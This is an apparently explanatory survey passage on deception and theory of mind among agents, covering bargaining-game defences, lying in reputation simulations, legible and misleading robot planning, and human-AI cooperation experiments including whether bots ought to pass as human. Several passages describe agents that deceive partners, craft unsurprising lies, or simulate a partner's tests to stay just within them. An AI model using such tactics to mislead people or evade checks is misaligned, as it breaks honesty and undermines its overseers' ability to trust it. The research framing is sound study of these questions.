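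Rejecting everything hurts the receiver too, but it removes the sender's profit, and an order-2 sender can foresee this. In the simulations, senders still posed as random, but they varied their offers and gave away more. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. The sender that insisted on keeping half refused to play under most settings. Offers that pass for random average about 0.5, which leaves this sender nothing above its minimum.

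The defence also worked in a zero-sum game. Without it, an order-2 player tried to mislead its opponent about which of two payoff tables applied, but an order-3 opponent saw through the bluff and won 2 points a round from the bluffer. With the defence, the bluffer noticed that its opponent was not behaving like an order-1 player and switched to the move with the best guaranteed result. In this game that was the honest move, and both players got 0.

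However, the receiver never learns who its partner is, and a sender that reasons more deeply can simulate the tests and stay just within their limits. Alon and colleagues accept that the defence encourages new forms of deception, but these are less profitable.

### The price of false alarms

A genuinely random sender sometimes produces a suspicious sequence by chance. If the tests are strict, the receiver then rules out the correct type, starts rejecting everything and loses the 0.5 it would have averaged in each remaining round. A random sender doesn't respond to the threat of rejection, so the receiver gains nothing to offset this loss.

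Because the receiver tests in every round and treats any failure as final, small error rates add up. If each of 12 tests had an independent 5% chance of wrongly ruling out the true type, the chance of at least one error would be 46%. The real tests reuse the same history, so their errors overlap and the overall chance is lower.

The defence is worth having only if deceivers are common enough. Suppose it raises a deceiver's average offer from 0.1 to 0.3, so that the receiver gains 2.4 over the game. Suppose also that one in five games with a random sender ends in a false alarm halfway through, and that the receiver loses 3 each time. The average loss per random sender is then 0.6, so the defence benefits the receiver on average only if more than a fifth of senders are deceivers.

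Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and none was best against all the senders. A receiver facing a deceiver earned between almost nothing and almost 0.5 a round, depending on the combination. Some settings cut its earnings by more than half compared with no defence. A graded response would probably do less damage than a permanent refusal, and Alon and colleagues suggest replacing the pass-or-fail result with a measure of how well each type fits.

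### Lies about other people

Agents can also deceive one another about third parties. In *A Reputation Game Simulation* (Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm, 2022), agents met in pairs and exchanged opinions on how honest some member of their group was. Each agent told the truth with a fixed probability and wanted others to think it honest. It stored its opinion of each member as two numbers, roughly counts of honest and dishonest statements. An agent that started with no information and counted eight honest statements and two lies would put the speaker's honesty at 75%.

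A liar starts from the opinion it thinks the listener already holds of an agent and shifts it slightly, upwards for itself and its friends and downwards for its enemies. A friend is anyone who has recently spoken of the liar more favourably than most others have.

Listeners differ in which clues they use:

- Most liars have a 10% chance of "blushing", which gives the lie away. A liar still gets through ten lies without blushing about 35% of the time.
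- A speaker that describes itself as less honest than the listener thought is probably telling the truth, since a liar would have flattered itself.
- Some listeners distrust any statement that differs a lot from what they already believe. Liars can exploit this, because they design their lies to be unsurprising, while an honest speaker with unwelcome news looks suspicious.
- The most capable listeners ask whether a statement is closer to the speaker's probable opinion or to their own opinion with a small push in one direction. The second suggests a lie.

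The last method needs theory of mind, as does constructing the lie.

The agents' limited memory also makes the group easier to mislead. A listener keeps a separate pair of numbers for each member, so when two members call each other liars, it can't record that at most one of them is honest. Enßlin and colleagues trace several effects to this loss of information, including echo chambers, self-deception and group opinions that stop changing. They also found that an agent could win over a listener almost completely by repeatedly praising itself.

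Self-deception matters because it lets an agent mislead others without lying. Agents learn about their own honesty partly from what others say about them, so flattery can raise an agent's estimate of its own honesty. The agent can then repeat that estimate sincerely, with no risk that blushing will reveal a lie. The researchers warn that some effects may come from their modelling choices, and these agents are much simpler than people or language models.

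### What it costs to keep up a false model

The order-2 sender did so well because one opening offer of 0.3 was enough to establish its disguise. A partner keeps believing a false model when it can't check the model, or checks only behaviour that is easy to fake. Many partners don't check much. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites evidence that people are generally poor at spotting deception, and a theory that they assume by default that others are telling the truth.

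The more a partner checks the things that matter to it, the more closely a disguised agent has to act like what it claims to be. A sender that passed every possible test for randomness would have to make offers just like a random sender's. In the table above, that would give each side about 6, twice what each gets when the receiver haggles. The receiver would still be wrong about the sender, but it would lose nothing by the mistake. So a partner doesn't always need to find out what an agent really is, as long as it can make the agent act in every way that matters like what it claims to be.

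Checks can deter cheating without covering every round. Suppose that in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, the partner checks each round with probability f, discovers a defection only if it checks that round, and defects for ever after discovering one. A secret defection gains the agent 2 points immediately. If the partner discovers it, the agent loses 2 points in every later round, or 2γ/(1 − γ) in total, where γ is again the weight of each round relative to the one before. The agent therefore gains from cheating only if f is below (1 − γ)/γ. When γ is 0.9, checking one round in nine is enough to deter it.

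This fails if the agent can tell which rounds the partner will check. It can then cooperate in those and defect in the rest, earning 2(1 − f) points a round more than an honest cooperator. But it must keep track of what its partner has seen and believes. If this takes effort worth k points a round, an honest cooperator does better when k is above 2(1 − f). If the partner checks nine rounds in ten, that threshold is only 0.2.

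Games between language models loosely fit this pattern. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's deceptive agents gained little against opponents that saw every move. The mafia agents in the MindGames competition did better against villagers, who saw only talk and votes. This is weak evidence about deception, however, because the mafia also started with more information.

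## Human partners: readable actions and disclosed identity

A robot clearing a table with someone has no reason to hide which object it is reaching for, unlike a player in matching pennies, who loses if the opponent predicts their move. If the person can tell early, she can pick up something else and stay out of the robot's way. The robot can make its goal clearer by choosing movements based on what she will infer from them. The buyer that hid its taste for oranges reasoned about the seller in the same way.

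### Legible motion

Legibility is how quickly an observer can infer an agent's goal from its actions. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes it from predictability, which is how well a motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict, for example when a hand reaches for one of two objects that stand close together. People usually expect the hand to move straight towards its target, but the straight paths to the two objects look much alike at first, so the expected motion is slow to reveal the goal.

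Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model an observer who expects efficient movement. Every path has a cost, such as its length, and V(X, G) is the lowest cost of getting from point X to goal G. Once the robot's hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, the observer gives each goal a probability proportional to:

P(G) × exp(V(S, G) − V(Q, G))

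P(G) is the goal's probability before the hand moves. The full formula also contains the cost of the path so far, which cancels out because it is the same for every goal. If cost is path length, the observer favours the goal that the hand has approached most.

The robot then scores a whole path by the probability that the observer gives to its true goal G\* at each time t, with a weight f(t) that is larger early on:

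legibility = ∫ P(G\* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

Suppose a cup stands 4 units straight ahead of the robot's hand, and a bottle stands 3 units to the right of the cup, 5 units from the hand. The robot is reaching for the bottle, and the observer initially considers both goals equally likely. The hand can go straight to the bottle, or move 3 units to the right and then 4 units forward. The table shows the probability that the observer gives to the bottle.

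| Distance the hand has moved | Straight path | Right first, then forward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 56% | 66% |
| 2 units | 66% | 79% |
| 3 units | 80% | 88% |
| 4 units | 93% | 90% |

After one unit of the straight path, the hand is 1 unit closer to the bottle but also 0.74 units closer to the cup. If it moves right instead, it gets only 0.53 units closer to the bottle but slightly farther from the cup, which is better evidence that it is reaching for the bottle. The detour lengthens the path from 5 units to 7, and it is clearer than the straight path only early in the movement, when the observer most needs the information.

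Dragan and Srinivasa's planner starts from the expected path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the score. The resulting path exaggerates the movement away from the other object, as an animator might, although nobody programmed the planner to exaggerate.

In some layouts, the robot can keep raising its score under this formula by swinging ever wider, because the formula assumes that observers never doubt the robot is heading for one of the two objects. Real observers do doubt this, so Dragan and Srinivasa limited how inefficient the path could be. They tested seven limits on 297 people, who watched a moving dot and stopped the video when they thought they knew its goal. Legibility rose with the limit up to 40 and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. They were more confident at a limit of 40 than with no exaggeration or at a limit of 320, and at 320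 they were more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

An earlier experiment compared a straight path with an exaggerated one for a dot, a person and a two-armed robot called HERB. Observers identified the goal sooner from the exaggerated paths, but the effect was small. Observers also found HERB's straight path no more expected than its exaggerated one. When the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, each gave a different reason for the path they imagined. One thought its large hand would knock over the other object, and another thought it would reach from above. Calculating a readable path is simple once the robot has a model of what an observer expects, but it may have to learn those expectations separately for each person.

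### Changing what the observer should believe

Legible motion is one case of a more general method. In an ordinary planning problem, an agent's reward depends on the state of the world and its own action. Miura and Zilberstein (2021), in *A unifying framework for observer-aware planning and its complexity*, let the reward also depend on what an observer believes. The designer lists the types the agent might be, such as its possible goals, and specifies how the observer updates the probability of each type. In the main version, the observer uses Bayes's rule and assumes that each type of agent usually takes the actions best for that type. The agent then plans as usual, and the designer can change its behaviour by changing the reward.

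| The reward is higher when the observer | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|
| Believes in the agent's true goal | Legible: the agent makes its goal clear |
| Doubts that the agent is acting at random | Expected: the agent makes visible progress |
| Believes in a false goal | Misleading: the agent acts as if it had another goal |
| Cannot tell the possible goals apart | Obscure: the agent keeps its options open |
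| Believes that the agent has some ability | Demonstrative: the agent shows what it can do |

In one of the examples, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. The most efficient way to spell ARMS starts by moving the S, but the most efficient way to spell RAMS can start the same way, so an observer can't tell from this move which word the agent is spelling. The legible plan puts the R on the A first. RAMS would then take more work to spell, so an observer who expects efficient behaviour will infer ARMS.

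Miura and Zilberstein also combine the rewards. In a maze with two possible goals, the legible agent makes a detour to show which one it is heading for, but the detour also makes it look slightly more like an agent moving at random. Adding a penalty for looking random shortens the detour, much as Dragan and Srinivasa's limit on how inefficient a path can be does.

This method is a special case of the I-POMDP, the framework in which an agent plans around a partner that is modelling it. It is easier to solve because it leaves out the observer's response, but as a result the agent may work to be understood even when the observer can do nothing useful with the information. The method also relies on the designer's account of how the observer thinks, and in most such accounts the observer takes the agent's behaviour at face value. That assumption is fairly safe when both want the agent to be understood,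 but an observer who suspects deception may read a move towards one goal as evidence that the agent is pursuing the other.

Later versions relax some of these assumptions. Miura and Zilberstein's *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* lets the agent send messages as well as act. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025) covers observers who see only part of what the agent does.

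### Working with a person in real time

In these models, the person only watches. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead studied people who worked with an agent while each side tried to understand the other. Each participant played a version of Overcooked with an agent running on GPT-4o mini. They cooked burgers worth 15 to 25 points each in a shared kitchen, where the aisles were narrow enough for the two to block each other.

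Each participant played three games with an agent that had a theory-of-mind module and three with one that did not. The module periodically wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans, which the agent used to adjust its behaviour. The researchers also divided participants into four groups according to who could send messages. The analysis covered 68 people, with 16 to 18 in each group. The table gives the average of each person's best score with each agent.

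| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 177 | 181 |
| Only the person | 176 | 169 |
| Only the agent | 169 | 170 |
| Both | 164 | 165 |

The module made no significant difference to team scores, but participants agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when it had the module, even though nobody had told them which agent had it. This effect was modest, and participants reported only a very slight improvement in how well they understood the agent. When they explained why they felt understood, most mentioned that the agent had complemented their work instead of repeating it.

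An agent can therefore seem more understanding without making the team more productive. In a preliminary test with a scripted partner, the module raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. But each agent played only ten games and scores varied widely, so the gain could be due to chance. Sivakumaran and colleagues later reported clearer gains from partner modelling in Overcooked, although their agents played with software partners rather than people.

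Teams did worst when both sides could send messages. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the effort of communicating. Participants moved their chef with the keyboard but had to click buttons with a mouse to send messages, and most sent fewer than one per game. Many also found it hard to read the agent's messages while cooking, so they watched what it did instead. Teams with two-way messages scored only about 15 points lower than teams with no messages, less than the value of one beef burger, and the groups were small. The result supports making an agent's actions easy to read in a fast task, but it is not evidence that conversation generally harms teamwork.

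### The cost of an honest label

A person and an agent working together in a kitchen share a goal, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma the person can gain by exploiting the agent. People may be more tempted to do this when they know their partner is a machine.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019), 698 people played at least 50 rounds of the game. About half played against another person and the others against S++, a learning program that rewards cooperation, forgives occasional lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The researchers told some participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

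| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

This design separates the effect of the partner's behavior from the effect of what the participant believed the partner was. Participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with people, whatever they had been told about their partner. Cooperation was higher with bots mainly because it declined between people as the game went on, while the bots kept it steady.

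Disclosing that a partner was a bot had the opposite effect, lowering cooperation by about 10 percentage points. Participants cooperated less with a partner they believed to be a bot. A bot that passed as human did better than a real person, but one that disclosed it was a bot did worse than a person known to be human. It matched human pairs only late in the game, after the human pairs' cooperation had declined.

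The program's learning may have added to the loss. S++ starts with the payoff from mutual cooperation as its target and lowers that target when it earns less, which makes it less likely to try cooperating again. The target fell further when participants knew S++ was a bot, so people's low expectations of a program can reduce the payoff it aims for.

Participants who read "bot" learned nothing about their partner's policy, as with the label that Weis and colleagues gave their learners. The experiment is therefore evidence about the negative effect of a label, but not about what would happen if people could see the policy itself.

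### Fair agents and conversation

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,152 participants in which language-model agents overcame the penalty when they acted fairly, but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

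The altruistic agents may have failed because unconditional cooperation is easy to exploit. A fair agent may have succeeded because it gave people a reason to cooperate, as the conditional policy did in the one-sided transparency example. But people may also simply prefer to deal with someone who treats both sides equally.

Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, tested whether conversation helps cooperation. They had 234 people play seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. The model had no memory of earlier games.

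| Partner and communication | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% | 45% |
| AI, chat before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Human, chat before every round | About 77% | 69% |

One conversation before the game produced almost all of the increase. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further conversation added little because GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. When cooperation broke down, the person had nearly always defected first.

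When participants could chat before every round, they showed no sign of a machine penalty. They cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with another person, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games. The gap in the final column is larger partly because the AI itself cooperated so reliably.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who played without chat or with another person were in Birmingham. The chat window before each round was 120 seconds with the AI, to allow for its slower replies, and 40 seconds with a person. These differences could plausibly account for an 8-point gap, but probably not for the 35-point rise after a single conversation. More importantly, no human pairs played without chat, so the experiment can't show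 whether conversation removed a machine penalty.

Conversation also had a much larger effect here than in Zhang and colleagues' kitchen. Participants had time set aside to talk, could write whatever they liked, and needed to settle on one of several equilibria. In the kitchen, messaging took time away from the work, and people could learn much of what they needed by watching.

### Testing the explanations

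The machine penalty could arise because people expect machines to defect. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues cite earlier research in which people believed that humans were more cooperative than artificial agents. But Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a human, yet cooperated with it less and felt less guilt about exploiting it.

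Weaker guilt better explains that result. If people are less guilt-averse towards a machine than towards a person, they will defect against the machine more often, even if they expect both to behave the same way.

The evidence from repeated play is less clear. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, the label made no significant difference in the first round but did in the second and third. The lack of a first-round gap might suggest that guilt isn't the whole explanation, but even a player who feels no guilt has a reason to cooperate at the start of a long game, which could hide the difference.

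Labelling a partner as a bot seems to have lowered people's cooperation generally, not just their willingness to return cooperation. In rounds two and three, participants cooperated less with a supposed bot whether it had previously cooperated or defected. They still reciprocated, cooperating more with partners that had cooperated.

Anwar and Georgalos estimated which strategies best described their participants' choices. When partners could chat before every round, an estimated 40% of people playing another person used tit-for-tat, compared with none of those playing the AI. An estimated 15% cooperated unconditionally with another person, compared with 40% with the AI. Reciprocating less with a machine can therefore mean treating it more kindly. But tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation look identical until the partner defects, and GPT-5.2 rarely defected, so many of the apparent unconditional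 cooperators may have had nothing to retaliate against.

No single explanation fits all of these results. A general dislike of machines doesn't easily explain Wang and colleagues' finding, since all their agents were machines and only the fair ones overcame the penalty. Weaker guilt may matter most in short encounters, where little else encourages cooperation, and less when people have talked to the machine and expect to interact with it again.

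### Whether experience repairs the loss

In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment, the disclosure penalty persisted over fifty rounds with the same bot, although the bot kept trying to cooperate. The researchers told another 190 participants that people tend to do better when they treat the bot as if it were human, but these participants behaved much like those who had not received the advice.

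Experience across several games looks more promising. Without chat, the participant and GPT-5.2 both cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. People may learn more about machines from several separate games than from one long interaction, where early defections can be hard to recover from. GPT-5.2 also cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, so participants repeatedly saw it start that way.

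But people also tend to cooperate more with one another as they gain experience with repeated games. Without human pairs playing under the same conditions for comparison, the rise could simply reflect a better understanding of the game rather than a change in how people see machines. Experience may restore some of the lost cooperation, but neither experiment demonstrates this, and even after the rise, cooperation remained 30 points below the level reached with a short chat.

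### Concealment and the right to know

If disclosure reduces cooperation, a designer might prefer to let a machine pass as human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had in mind Google's telephone assistant Duplex, which booked appointments with realistic hesitations in its speech and had already drawn criticism for misleading the people it called. The efficiency argument is that concealment could benefit those people too, since participants in the experiment who cooperated more also tended to earn more. The researchers compare concealment to orchestral auditions behind a screen, which prevent a jury's prejudices from affecting its choice.

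The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge. The screen serves fairness to musicians as well as efficiency, but nobody owes a machine the same fairness, and deceiving people may fail to respect their dignity and autonomy. A jury also knows about the screen and has agreed to it. A machine can't ask someone for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is a machine, so people would have to accept a general policy in advance.

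Such a policy might undo the benefit. Suppose half of all partners are bots, and people cooperate 10 points less with a partner they know is a bot. With honest labels, the average loss is 5 points. If everyone knows that bots may pass as human, people will see each partner as 50% likely to be a bot. If cooperation falls in proportion to suspicion, they will cooperate 5 points less with everyone, including other people. The average loss is the same, but human partners now share it. Concealment increases average cooperation only if people underestimate how many bots there are, or if their cooperation falls less than in proportion to their suspicion.

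The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt, quoted in Nature Middle East's (2019) coverage of the experiment, argued that people should have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine in most situations, and at least wherever the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He also warned that focusing on efficiency could mean overlooking hard-to-measure benefits of dealing with another person. People may have good reasons to treat a machine differently, for instance because it can record everything they tell it or works for a company whose interests differ from theirs.

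The case for concealment also assumes that disclosure reduces cooperation, and the newer experiments weaken that assumption. Wang and colleagues' fair agents overcame the penalty, and people who talked with a disclosed GPT-5.2 cooperated at least as much as people who talked with each other. A designer who can get that result with fair behaviour and a short conversation has little to gain from deception. The argument for concealment is strongest for brief encounters without conversation, where neither remedy has much time to work, but people are also least likely to discover the deception in those encounters.
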